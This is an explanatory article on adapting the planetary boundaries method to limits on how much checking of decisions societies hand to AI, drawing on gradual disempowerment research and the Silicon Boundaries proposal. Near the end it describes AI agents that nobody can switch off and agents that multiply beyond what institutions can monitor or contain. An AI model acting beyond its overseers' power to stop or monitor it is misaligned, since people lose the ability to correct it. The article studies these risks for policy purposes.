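# Planetary boundaries as a model for limits on how much oversight societies hand to AI

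## Planetary boundaries and the handing of oversight to AI: the basic ideas

Planetary boundaries are limits on human pressure on the Earth. Scientists who study the planet as a single system tie each limit to something measurable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and set it where the risk of large-scale change begins to rise. A small, recent literature, including a proposal called Silicon Boundaries, applies the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) and examines whether societies could set comparable limits on how much of the checking and correcting of decisions they hand to AI systems.

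Harm to the environment and harm from handing oversight to AI can both build up through many small steps, none of which is a disaster by itself. A farmer drains a wet meadow, or a hospital manager lets software sort the day's referrals, and both probably have good reasons. But a thousand drained meadows may leave a region without its wading birds, and a thousand such decisions by managers may leave a health service in which few people can still tell whether the software sorts referrals well, even though nobody chose either outcome.

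### Accidents and slow pressures

Much risk analysis uses an event-based model, in which analysts name a harmful event, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with a tolerable level. Nuclear safety is the textbook example. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers put the chance of a core melting at one in 100,000 per reactor per year. A country with 50 reactors then faces roughly one chance in 2,000 of a meltdown each year, and its regulator can ask whether that is low enough, given the damage a meltdown would do. Analysts trace the ways a meltdown could happen, estimate the probability of each, and look for the change to a valve or procedure that would lower the total most.

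The same arithmetic applies to some harms from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a language model that offers wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

The loss of species does not fit this model. It has no date, and a yearly probability would be meaningless because the loss is already under way. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) puts the current rate of extinction at no less than tens to hundreds of times the average of the past 10 million years, and reports that about one million of an estimated eight million plant and animal species are under threat. An analyst of a cumulative pressure like this needs a quantity to follow over time and a reference state to compare it with. The analyst must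 also judge how far from that state people can go before the living world stops supplying what they depend on. Probability still matters, since nobody knows exactly when that would happen, but it is no longer what the analyst calculates first.

### The 2009 proposal

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, proposed a general method for pressures of this sort. Johan Rockström, the founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, led the group, which named nine processes that help to keep the Earth in a stable condition:

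- climate change
- ocean acidification
- depletion of the ozone layer
- the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles
- freshwater use
- the conversion of land
- the loss of biological diversity
- chemical pollution
- the load of fine particles (aerosols) in the air

The group offered figures for seven of the nine boundaries and had none yet for chemical pollution and aerosols. It called its figures "rough, first estimates only" and judged that humanity had already passed three of the boundaries: climate, biodiversity and nitrogen.

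The *control variable* is the measurable quantity that scientists use to track pressure on a process. For climate, it is chiefly the concentration of carbon dioxide. For biodiversity, the 2009 group used the number of species per million that go extinct each year. The *boundary* is the value of that variable that people choose as the limit.

A *threshold*, or tipping point, is a different thing. It is a level of pressure at which a system changes abruptly or starts to change by itself. Arctic sea ice shows the mechanism: bright ice reflects sunlight, and as it melts it uncovers dark water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. Thresholds, Rockström and colleagues wrote, exist whatever people prefer. Boundaries do not, because somebody has to decide how much distance from danger is enough, and the group said openly that this decision involves value judgements. (How scientists arrive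 at the actual numbers is a matter for the next section.)

Some boundaries are not based on a known threshold. The 2009 group found no global tipping point for the conversion of land, but still set a boundary because the steady loss of forests and other carbon stores could make thresholds elsewhere more likely to be crossed, for example in the climate. Richardson and colleagues say more bluntly that the positions of boundaries do not predict any single shift in the state of the Earth. Much of the later argument about AI depends on this point. If a boundary required a proven threshold, the comparison would fail because none has been proven for oversight.

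In the *zone of increasing risk* beyond the boundary, harm becomes more likely, but the exact danger point is unknown. For carbon dioxide, Richardson and colleagues set the boundary at 350 parts per million and the top of the zone at 450, above which they consider the risk high. In *Gaia* (2023), Katherine Richardson, who led the study, compared a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, since a reading above 120/80 raises the risk of a heart attack but does not guarantee one.

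The *baseline* is the reference state that the scientists take as known to be safe. They use the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years, during which people took up farming and built cities. Between the early farming period and the Industrial Revolution, average global temperature varied by only about half a degree either way, and carbon dioxide stood at around 280 parts per million before industry. The Holocene serves as the baseline partly because it was stable and partly because no civilisation has lived in any other conditions. A planet is in the *safe operating space* when every control variable stays within its boundary. The boundaries depend on one another, so crossing one can change where the others can safely be set.

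Scientists have revised the scheme several times, and the number of boundaries they consider crossed has risen. Richardson and colleagues counted six in 2023, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) counts seven.

### Handing over a task and handing over the checking

Here, delegation means letting an AI system do or decide something that people used to do or decide. Oversight means understanding a process well enough to judge it, and using that understanding to correct or stop it. Both parts are necessary, so an inspector who sees a fault but cannot halt the production line does not have oversight, and neither does an official who can halt it but does not know when to.

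At a software company, one programmer might write a change to the code and another review it before it goes into the product. The company then lets an AI system write the changes, while programmers still review them. It has delegated the writing but kept the checking, because someone still knows what the code does and can reject it. Later, because review has become the slowest step, the company lets a second AI system review the first one's changes. The programmers now see a summary, or only the changes that the second system flags.

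The product may be no worse for this, and may well be better if the reviewing system catches faults that tired people miss. But the programmers now rely on the reviewing system for their belief that the code is sound. If both systems miss the same kind of fault, nobody on the staff is likely to find it.

The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. It can widen even when nobody cuts back on review, because the need for oversight can grow. Suppose a team produces 50 changes a week and reads them all. If AI raises its output to 500 and the team still reads 50, then 450 go unread. These numbers are invented, and 450 overstates the gap, since many changes don't need careful review.

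In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect something similar in government. Citizens and courts can question a human official, but according to the paper, the workings of an AI-run bureaucracy might be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review that does take place may itself depend on more AI.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

That remark belongs to a larger argument about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of people by AI. This argument is the main reason to want a limit on delegation. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these institutions serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Less obviously, institutions also depend on people's work and consent to function, and this dependence has kept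 them roughly in line with what people want, even where nobody was voting.

Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI systems do the work instead, workers will no longer receive most of the money, and firms will produce for whoever does.

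The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government that lives off taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to educate them and listen to them. A government that relies on human police and officials has to consider that they might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live off oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. These states are the closest historical evidence they have, but the comparison is only partial because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

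The account of culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have so far needed human minds to spread, and a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could remove this check, because a harmful ideology could then survive without thriving human followers.

The three can restrain each other, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in any direction. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Remedies can also shift the problem from one institution to another. If a state taxes the profits of AI and pays every citizen an income, it deals with poverty, but its citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives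 the government power over them.

All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The usual indicators might also look excellent, because in the milder version of the scenario people grow richer while their share in economic decisions shrinks. Neither tests of individual systems nor growth figures would reveal this loss of influence.

Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up, and states to face the same pressure from rival states. Much of the argument depends on this pressure, which would be weaker where customers, insurers or courts reward work that a person has checked. The loss of oversight might then stop early. The paper supports its expectation with reasons and precedents but no measurements. Later critiques, including *Why do we need social singularity?*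 (2026), have questioned the mechanisms. The claim that the losses reinforce one another needs a separate test.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had drawn a related distinction a year earlier between two hypotheses about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects). On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger from AI is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system far more intelligent than people. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems society relies on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

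Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with an imagined 2040. Fabricated video and text have made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use hijacked household devices against power grids, and automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end a civilisation alone, but together they leave it unable to absorb a further shock. She likens the pattern to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but add up to change the climate.

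Kasirzadeh's accumulative path still ends in a crash, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence for good without one. This difference affects what a boundary would protect. In Kasirzadeh's version, it would protect a society's capacity to withstand shocks. An estimate of the chance of the final shock would be of little use, since the same shock might have done only slight damage twenty years earlier. In the version based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the boundary would protect people's ability to take decisions back.

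Analysts can try to fit such slow processes into an event-based model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does so with a flowchart that leads from capable AI, through its widespread use, to people who have lost their jobs and cannot afford to live. But the "event" in the middle of the chart, the displacement of human labour, is a trend, and the paper acknowledges that no single agent or defining event causes this kind of risk.

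Kasirzadeh writes that the build-up might cross "critical thresholds", but locating them is outside the scope of her paper. No published proposal appears to have measured such a threshold for oversight. People who take the problem seriously can take three views of how to set a limit on delegation.

The first view is that researchers should look for boundaries for oversight much as Earth-system scientists do, by tracking measurable variables and drawing a line where the risk of a loss that people cannot easily reverse begins to rise. The second is that limits on delegation are political choices about what people want to keep deciding for themselves, so measurement could not discover them. The third is that the limit should depend on the probability and severity of particular harms, as it does for a reactor, and that delegation is acceptable wherever the estimated risk stays below a tolerable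 level.

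## How scientists set a planetary boundary

Earth-system scientists set a planetary boundary in six steps. They choose a process, find a variable that tracks it, take the Holocene as the baseline, estimate the range in which danger may begin, put the boundary at the cautious end of that range, and mark the other end as the start of high risk. Anyone who wants to limit delegation to AI in the same way would have to repeat all six steps for oversight. The climate boundary is the easiest example to follow because instruments measure its main variable directly.

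### From a process to a number

Scientists set a boundary for a process if it helps regulate the state of the whole planet. Running out of copper ore would hurt many industries, but it would leave the climate, oceans and living world much as they are, so copper has no boundary.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes a control variable as, ideally, the dominant parameter that explains the state of a process. For climate, carbon dioxide concentration comes close. But other gases also warm the planet, and many fine particles cool it, so scientists also track radiative forcing. This is the change, in watts per square metre, that people have made to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. When scientists can't measure the dominant parameter, they choose a proxy, based partly on what global data exist.

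Control variables also measure different points between cause and harm. *The Planetary Accounting Framework* classes the nitrogen that people take out of the air as a pressure, the carbon dioxide concentration as a state, and the extinction rate as an impact. People can cut a pressure directly, and a rising pressure gives early warning, but it may be many causal steps away from any damage. An impact is closer to what people care about, but much of the damage may have happened by the time it shows up.

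The scientists next set a baseline, which for carbon dioxide is the pre-industrial concentration of 280 parts per million. They put the boundary higher, at 350 parts per million. The Potsdam Institute points out that nobody can return the planet to its pre-industrial condition, and the aim is only a "Holocene-like" state that can support farms and cities. At 350 parts per million, warming is about 0.4°C, which is still within the Holocene range.

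The hard part is estimating where danger begins, and for climate much of the evidence came from the distant past. Rockström and colleagues noted in 2009 that the planet was largely ice-free until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100, so a concentration between 350 and 550 might eventually melt the polar ice sheets. They also argued that the usual climate models underestimated eventual warming because they left out slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets. They set the boundary at 350 and treated the range up to 550 as uncertain.

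Six years later, *Planetary Boundaries: Guiding Human Development on a Changing Planet* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) lowered the top of the range, where high risk begins, by 100 parts per million to 450, because heatwaves and the loss of polar ice were already increasing. It left the boundary at 350 because that was already at the cautious end of the range.

### Where judgement comes in

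The Potsdam Institute describes setting a boundary as risk assessment based on models, published research and expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their estimates. The specialists look for the level of change that would be a significant departure from the Holocene and risk destabilising the process the boundary covers. Measurements can inform that estimate but cannot determine what counts as "significant".

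Choosing the cautious end of the range is a different kind of judgement, about how much risk to accept. Another group could agree that danger begins somewhere between 350 and 450 parts per million but set its boundary in the middle, at 400, without making a scientific error. Carbon dioxide passed 350 in the late 1980s and 400 in the mid-2010s, so that group would have announced the crossing more than 25 years later than one that chose 350. Some critics regard choices like this as political ones presented as scientific.

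Scientists rely even more on judgement where the evidence shows no particular threshold, and ecologists disagree about whether the living world has a global one at all. The scientists then have to decide how much gradual change to allow. Tipping points in other processes give them some help. For example, a large change in freshwater alters how much plants grow and so how much carbon the land stores. That affects the climate, which does have tipping points, so the limit for freshwater can take account of the danger to the climate.

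### Biosphere integrity and its changing variables

The scientists have used the same variable for carbon dioxide since 2009, but they have twice changed what they measure for the living world. Their reasons matter to anyone who hopes to measure something as diffuse as oversight.

Rockström and colleagues began with the extinction rate, setting the boundary at ten extinctions per million species per year and the start of high risk at 100. They estimated that the actual rate was already above 100. Judging by the fossil record, the natural rate was between 0.1 and 1. If the Earth has eight million species, the boundary would allow 80 extinctions a year, and high risk would begin at 800. They had found no threshold at ten, and they called the extinction rate an interim indicator because scientists had no overall measure of how living things regulate the planet.

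The extinction rate has weaknesses for this purpose. A fish species that has lost 99% of its population still counts as surviving, even though it does little of what it once did in the sea. Extinctions also tend to come long after the damage that causes them. And every species has equal weight in the rate, so losing a rare beetle on one island counts as much as losing a tree that many other species in a forest depend on.

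Steffen and colleagues divided the boundary in two. They kept the extinction rate as a measure of genetic diversity, the variety that lets life adapt to new conditions. They added the Biodiversity Intactness Index to measure what living things do in the Earth system. The index estimates how abundant wild species are in a region compared with pre-industrial times. If land use had halved the numbers of some groups of species and left the rest untouched, the index would be between 50% and 100%.

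"Planetary Boundaries: Guiding Human Development on a Changing Planet" (2015) set the boundary for the Biodiversity Intactness Index at 90%, with high risk at 30% and below. It attributed this very wide range to how little was known about the link between the index and the behaviour of the Earth system. Its only reading was 84%, for southern Africa alone.

Richardson and colleagues replaced the index in 2023 with the human appropriation of net primary production. The index relied on experts' estimates of how land use affects wildlife, which exist for only some parts of the world, and nobody could connect it to the planet's flows of energy and carbon. Net primary production is the carbon plants take in through photosynthesis minus what they burn to stay alive. Nearly all other life on land feeds on it, directly or indirectly. People appropriate part of it when they harvest crops and timber,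 and when they convert land to uses that reduce plant growth.

The boundary is 10% of Holocene production, high risk begins at 20%, and Richardson and colleagues put the current value at 30%. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives Holocene production as about 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so people could safely take about 5.5 billion tonnes but now take around 16.5 billion. The variable has a proper baseline because models can calculate it for any year and region, including years long before anyone counted wildlife.

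| Control variable | Boundary | High risk | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide concentration | 350 parts per million | from 450 | 417 (2023 paper) |
| Extinction rate | 10 per million species per year | from 100 | above 100 |
| Biodiversity Intactness Index | 90% | from 30% downwards | 84%, southern Africa only |
| Human appropriation of net primary production | 10% of Holocene production | from 20% | 30% |

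In 2015, the intactness index showed the functioning of the biosphere slightly past its boundary. By 2023, the measure of plant production showed it far into the high-risk zone. Eight years of further damage cannot explain a jump of that size. The result was much worse mainly because scientists had, for good reasons, changed what they measured.

The baseline matters in a similar way. *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, an article in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling about the Potsdam Institute's 2026 assessment, puts the human share of potential plant production on land at about a quarter, rather than 30%. People may be taking just as much from a larger total. Extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, and *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts the added growth at more than 15 billion tonnes a year. The same 16.5 billion tonnes would be 30% of Holocene production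 but only about 24% of a total of 70 billion. The different baselines probably explain the gap between the two percentages, and a baseline that rises with human pressure can make that pressure look smaller.

The Earth Commission, an international group that adds questions of justice to the planetary boundaries, chose a different variable for the same process, the share of the world's land covered by largely intact natural areas. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* proposed a range of 50–60% with only "medium confidence" and noted that some studies call for as much as 80%. The disagreement over variables does not undermine the general warning, since all these groups agree that the living world is in trouble, but it does make any single figure for biosphere integrity less certain than the figure for carbon dioxide.

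### Novel entities and the capacity to check

Novel entities are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other materials that are new to the Earth system, along with natural substances, such as heavy metals, that people have spread in unusual amounts. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Safe planetary boundary for pollutants, including plastics, exceeded, say researchers* (2022), an estimated 350,000 types of manufactured chemicals are on the world market, and chemical production has grown fifty-fold since 1950. Nobody could work out a safe concentration for each chemical, let alone for every mixture.

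Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues argued in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2022) that humanity had left the safe operating space because production and releases of novel entities were growing faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them. If, to use invented numbers, companies introduce 2,000 substances a year and regulators can assess 500, the backlog grows by 1,500 a year, whether or not any of the new substances turns out to be harmful. A society can close the gap by releasing fewer substances or assessing more of them.

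Richardson and colleagues turned this argument into a control variable, the percentage of synthetic chemicals released into the environment without adequate safety testing. They set the boundary at zero. They reported that people had crossed it, but gave no current percentage and no high-risk line.

A limit on the percentage of chemicals that are untested takes longer to meet than a limit on the rate of release, because the percentage includes chemicals already in use. If the regulators in the example raised their capacity to 3,000 a year, they would immediately be assessing 1,000 more chemicals a year than companies release. At that pace, clearing the backlog of 300,000 unassessed substances would take three centuries. The share would stay above zero until then, so a society might do everything right and still be outside the boundary for generations.

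In *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”* (2022), Jan Kunnas, a researcher at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, objected to the whole construction. He agreed that the world had probably gone too far, but pointed out that Persson and colleagues had not shown where the boundary was. He argued that they had measured the ability of chemical screening to keep pace with new chemicals, which is "not a planetary boundary, but a societal boundary". He wanted a moratorium on new chemicals until regulators had cleared the backlog, or at least for them to assess substances faster than companies introduce them.

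In their reply, *Response to Comment* (2022), Persson and colleagues conceded that they had no quantitative boundary and called the search for a single number for so many different substances "intractable". They defended acting without one, arguing that uncertainty about serious or irreversible threats is no reason to delay prevention. They also said they were not calling for zero production. Kunnas hoped to eliminate the category of novel entities in the long run. Persson and colleagues suggested that the discussion may at that point shift from a planetary boundary to "societal self-constraint".

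Kunnas also gave an example that poses a problem for any limit based on checking. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were non-toxic and non-flammable, and people considered them mostly harmless. Companies had made them for around 40 years when two chemists showed in 1974 that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The first treaty to regulate them came into force 15 years later. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed an ordinary safety test in the 1930s because nobody knew to test for effects on ozone, so a society that had tested every chemical could still have damaged its ozone layer.

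Researchers within the field have since criticized the zero limit. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several Potsdam Institute scientists, write in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that it is logical as a strict form of precaution but unattainable in practice, since societies rely on these substances. It is also inconsistent with the other boundaries, which tolerate some risk. The carbon dioxide boundary, for example, is 350 parts per million rather than the preindustrial 280. And a limit of zero doesn't help regulators decide which chemicals or regions to deal with first.

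Jahnke and colleagues propose three kinds of control variable instead, for production, accumulation in the environment, and harm to ecosystems. Production figures would come early enough to prevent harm, but companies keep much of the data confidential. To track accumulation, scientists could measure concentrations in places such as the polar regions and the deep sea, where pollution arrives from far away or leaves very slowly. To measure harm, they could expose living cells to water or soil samples and observe the combined effect of everything in the samples, including unidentified substances. This scheme is better than the existing number, which is hard to use well, but it cannot replace that number yet because none of its variables has a boundary value.

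Of the nine boundaries, this one is closest in form to the oversight gap, because both concern things that arrive faster than people can examine them. This comparison is an inference, since Persson and colleagues do not discuss AI. If it holds, Kunnas's objection is weaker for oversight than for chemicals. Measuring society's capacity to check chemicals gives a chemist little information about the state of the planet, but when people delegate to AI, the capacity to check is what they want to protect. The lesson of the chlorofluorocarbons applies fully to AI, since reviewers of an AI system's work can only check for faults they have thought of.

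### How crossing one boundary tightens another

Rockström and colleagues set each boundary assuming that people were respecting the others, although they knew this was false. Crossing one boundary can affect others. Clearing forest in the Amazon, for instance, could affect water supplies as far away as Tibet.

Carbon is one example of this. Land and sea have together absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since industrialisation, according to Miljö & Utveckling, but uptake on land has been fairly flat since about 2000. To illustrate with round figures, if people emit 40 billion tonnes a year and nature absorbs half, 20 billion stay in the air. If damage to forests and soils cuts the absorbed share to 40%, 24 billion stay. People would then have to cut emissions by one sixth, to about 33 billion tonnes, just to make up for the damage. The boundary for carbon dioxide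 stays at 350 parts per million but becomes harder to meet.

The danger point can also move. A rainforest makes part of its own rain because its trees return water to the air. If people clear enough of it, the remaining forest may dry out at a level of warming that an intact forest would survive. A carbon dioxide limit that was safe for the intact forest may then be too high.

Steffen and colleagues chose climate and biosphere integrity as the two core boundaries because a large and lasting breach of either could by itself push the Earth into a new state, and because both interact with all the others. Novel entities also affect several processes. Jahnke and colleagues give the example of antibiotics, which spread resistance genes among microbes around the world and so disturb the living systems that the biosphere boundary is meant to protect.

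Because of these connections, a government that kept to eight of the boundaries and ignored the ninth could find that the eight had become too generous. But the published values are fixed numbers, and nobody recalculates the carbon dioxide boundary each time the forests shrink. Although the interactions are among the best-supported ideas in the scheme, the methods for including them in the calculations are among its least developed parts.

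### The Planetary Health Check 2026

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research applies the method every year in its Planetary Health Check. In the September 2026 edition, more than 60 scientists assess the nine processes using 13 control variables, one or two per process, and find that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* places climate change, biosphere integrity, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and novel entities in the high-risk zone. Land conversion, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Aerosols and the ozone layer remain within their boundaries, although aerosols exceed a regional limit in South Asia.

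Climate is in the high-risk zone, apparently because of its second variable, radiative forcing. The assessment gives a carbon dioxide concentration of 426 parts per million, which is well above the boundary but below the high-risk line of 450. For radiative forcing, Richardson and colleagues set the boundary at 1 watt per square metre and the start of high risk at 1.5, and they put the actual value at 2.91. They apparently place a process in the zone of its worse variable, which is a cautious rule and again a choice.

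The number of crossed boundaries rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025, when ocean acidification was added. Much of this increase reflects a worsening planet, but some comes from changes in what scientists measure. Novel entities could not count as crossed until scientists defined a boundary for them, and freshwater was added after they began to include soil water available to plants. The trend in a single variable with a fixed definition, such as carbon dioxide, is therefore better evidence of change than the total.

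The Potsdam Institute credits the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chlorofluorocarbons, with reversing the trend in ozone depletion after a regional breach of the boundary over Antarctica. The recovery has slowed, according to the 2026 assessment, but it still shows that a society can bring a variable back towards safety if it knows which substance to cut and the damage has not become permanent.

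### Working without the probability of an event

These steps show a government which way a variable is moving and how far it has gone, without estimating the chance of a particular disaster. Carbon dioxide, for example, is rising, and at 426 parts per million it is about three quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line. A government can act on that before anyone has proved which ice sheet will melt or which harvest will fail. It also cannot excuse each new power station on the ground that one more makes no measurable difference, because the variable reflects the emissions from all of them together.

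Distances from the boundary cannot be compared between processes, because each scale has its own units and its own zone of uncertainty. People take three times the plant production that the boundary allows, while carbon dioxide is at about 1.2 times its limit, but this does not mean the first problem is two and a half times as serious. The word "risk" in the names of the zones does not refer to a percentage.

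A boundary also does not specify when harm will occur. According to the Potsdam Institute, even in the high-risk zone the danger is to the Earth system's long-term stability. Harm might come within a decade or after a century, abruptly or gradually, and it will affect some regions long before others. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall that will last until 2080 needs to know how likely a flood of a given height is, and cannot work that out from the carbon dioxide boundary.

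## Proposals for a safe operating space for AI use

A hospital that uses software to sort referrals can check whether its own patients do worse. But it has no reason to check how many doctors nationwide could still sort referrals without the software, since that number depends on what every other hospital does. Because of such gaps, people who want boundaries for delegation to AI argue that someone should track the combined effect of many separate decisions and agree on a limit while that effect can still be reversed.

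Delegating work to AI gets harder to reverse with time, and even a trial can become very hard to undo. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how an organisation that adopts an AI system redesigns its dashboards around the system's output, cuts staff, and lets its procedures for unusual cases lapse. A government that waits for proof of harm might get it only after the people who could have taken the work back have retired.

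A shared limit would also help organisations that want to be careful. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that would keep its human reviewers if its rivals had to keep theirs.

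Researchers can try to set limits on how much oversight societies hand to AI even without good numbers. The first planetary boundaries were also rough and incomplete, but they gave other scientists something definite to correct.

### Silicon Boundaries

Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs and Ben Caldecott of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, both researchers in sustainable finance, have made the most direct attempt to apply the planetary boundaries method to AI. They published a first report on Silicon Boundaries in March 2026, after workshops, interviews and a literature review. They define Silicon Boundaries as thresholds at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to societal instability outweighs their benefits. Beyond these thresholds, they write, change may be abrupt and in some cases irreversible.

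The related technologies include social media, robots and quantum computers. What they have in common with AI is that they depend on computing power, and so on silicon chips. The argument is that societies need certain conditions to function, such as trust between people, working institutions, an economy that most people can take part in, and reasonable health. The boundaries fall into nine categories:

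- information integrity and shared reality
- social cohesion and connectedness
- political stability
- economic participation and distributional stability
- physical and mental health
- safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence
- financial stability and capital misallocation
- rights, consent and human dignity
- environmental sustainability

The March report counts more than thirty boundaries in these categories, and the later project page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, counts 45. None of them has a value yet, and the project page says the group is "now defining workable thresholds". Earth-system scientists set a boundary in six steps, and Thomä and Caldecott have so far taken roughly the first, choosing the processes. They choose less strictly than the Earth-system scientists do, since their list includes sedentary behaviour, which harms many people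 but does not obviously threaten the stability of a society.

The report does estimate the size of some possible harms. For example, it puts the mental health costs at about 2% of US gross domestic product and suggests that they could double. But these estimates of damage don't show a government how much use of the technology is too much.

The numbers are supposed to come from a three-year research programme. The group's press release, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), lists six workstreams. In one, researchers will develop indicators for the boundaries and ask experts to score them. In another, they will trace how AI causes harm and quantify the risks. The other four cover scenarios and how far market prices fail to reflect them; jobs and skills; tools for investors; and recommendations for public policy.

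Unlike the other categories, the environmental one covers AI's own burden on the planet: the energy and water that data centres use, the mining and manufacture of hardware, and electronic waste. Thomä and Caldecott expect digital services to add less than 0.1°C to global warming, although the local effects on water, pollution and electricity prices may be significant. Existing planetary boundaries, such as those for climate and freshwater, already cover much of this burden, and a proposed tenth boundary would cover waste heat. Oversight is a separate problem, since a data centre could run entirely on solar power and still host systems whose decisions nobody checks.

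### The entries that concern oversight

Three of the entries directly concern oversight. Under rights, consent and human dignity, Thomä and Caldecott list the loss of meaningful human agency in consequential decisions. An official who signs 300 AI-written refusals of housing benefit in a day formally makes each decision but has no time to judge it. The main difficulty is determining whether agency is "meaningful", because a count of signatures would show no change.

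The same category includes deployments that nobody can revoke, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. No single person can switch such an agent off. Oversight requires people to understand what a system is doing and to be able to stop it, but here they might understand what the agent is doing wrong and still be unable to stop it.

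Under safety and security, the list includes agents that multiply beyond what institutions can monitor, govern or contain. This is the oversight gap across a whole society, and it resembles the argument about untested chemicals in the novel entities boundary.

Other entries touch on oversight, such as doctors' loss of professional autonomy, which is listed under health. But oversight has no category of its own, and its parts would need different variables. Whether anyone can revoke a deployment is close to a yes-or-no question, the number of agents per inspector is a ratio, and human agency might be a share of decisions. Setting a boundary for oversight would require collecting these entries from several categories and deciding how they fit together.

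### What the definition would allow

Planetary boundaries are meant to keep the Earth away from danger, however large the benefits of crossing them. Burning coal has made many people richer, but the boundary for carbon dioxide stays at 350 parts per million. Under Thomä and Caldecott's definition, gains can offset danger. For example, a country that gets 1,000 units of benefit from AI and 900 units of harm from the instability it causes would be inside the boundary, even if most of that harm came from courts, officials and voters losing the power to reverse decisions.

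The point where costs exceed benefits may also come too late to serve as a warning. Suppose a tax authority hands a growing share of its assessments to AI. The savings rise steadily and the harm stays small until the share reaches 70%, when the last experienced assessors leave and nobody can take the work back. The harm then jumps above the savings. The cost-benefit definition therefore puts the boundary at 70%, the danger point itself. An Earth-system scientist who knew only that the danger began between 50% and 80% would have set the boundary at 50%.

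In the press release, Caldecott also defines a Silicon Boundary as the point at which the scale or nature of AI begins to erode one of the conditions a society needs. He equates this with the point at which costs start to outweigh benefits, but erosion can begin while the benefits are still many times larger.

The erosion definition suits oversight better. Researchers could follow one condition, such as the number of assessors who can work unaided, without first valuing everything AI does. But this definition might set the boundary very early, because almost any useful tool erodes some skill. Someone would still have to decide how much erosion is acceptable, as Earth-system scientists do for processes with no known threshold.

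### Differences from carbon

Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the relationship between computing power and societal harm is much less linear than the one between carbon emissions and warming, because the harm also depends on how people deploy the technology and how society responds. Researchers have not settled what that relationship is, and nobody knows the level of computing at which total harms outweigh the benefits. That level probably differs between personal and societal uses, so a country might want less computing for entertainment and more for health care. Thomä and Caldecott also point to serious research on the benefits of computing, now and in the long run.

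All this makes it hard to choose a control variable. A diagram in the report suggests three candidates (screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power) and puts question marks where the climate side has a limit of 1.5°C. The report develops computing power the furthest, comparing it to a carbon budget. If society chose to stay within the boundaries, some of the computing power that companies plan to build would become "stranded", like coal that its owners can never burn.

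Compute is probably a poor variable for oversight. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a hospital or a casino, but the effect of an hour of computing on oversight depends on how it is used. A film studio may use thousands of chips for visual effects without weakening oversight, while a small program on one server may decide which families lose their housing benefit. A limit on total compute would restrict the studio before it restricted the benefits program.

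Screen time could even fall as oversight weakens. A clerk who hands a whole job to an AI agent will probably spend less time on a screen, and will also know less about the job. Screen time may work well as a measure for teenagers' sleep, and compute for electricity demand, but a boundary for oversight needs a variable that more directly measures how much people check the AI's work. A later section covers whether a good one exists.

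### Limits that move, and a lower edge

Thomä said at the launch that Silicon Boundaries, crucially, can move, unlike planetary boundaries. Stronger regulation, better digital literacy and robust institutions push them outwards, so that a society can absorb more AI. They move inwards when institutions weaken or when companies design technology to exploit people's vulnerabilities. A country that trained more auditors could therefore delegate more to AI.

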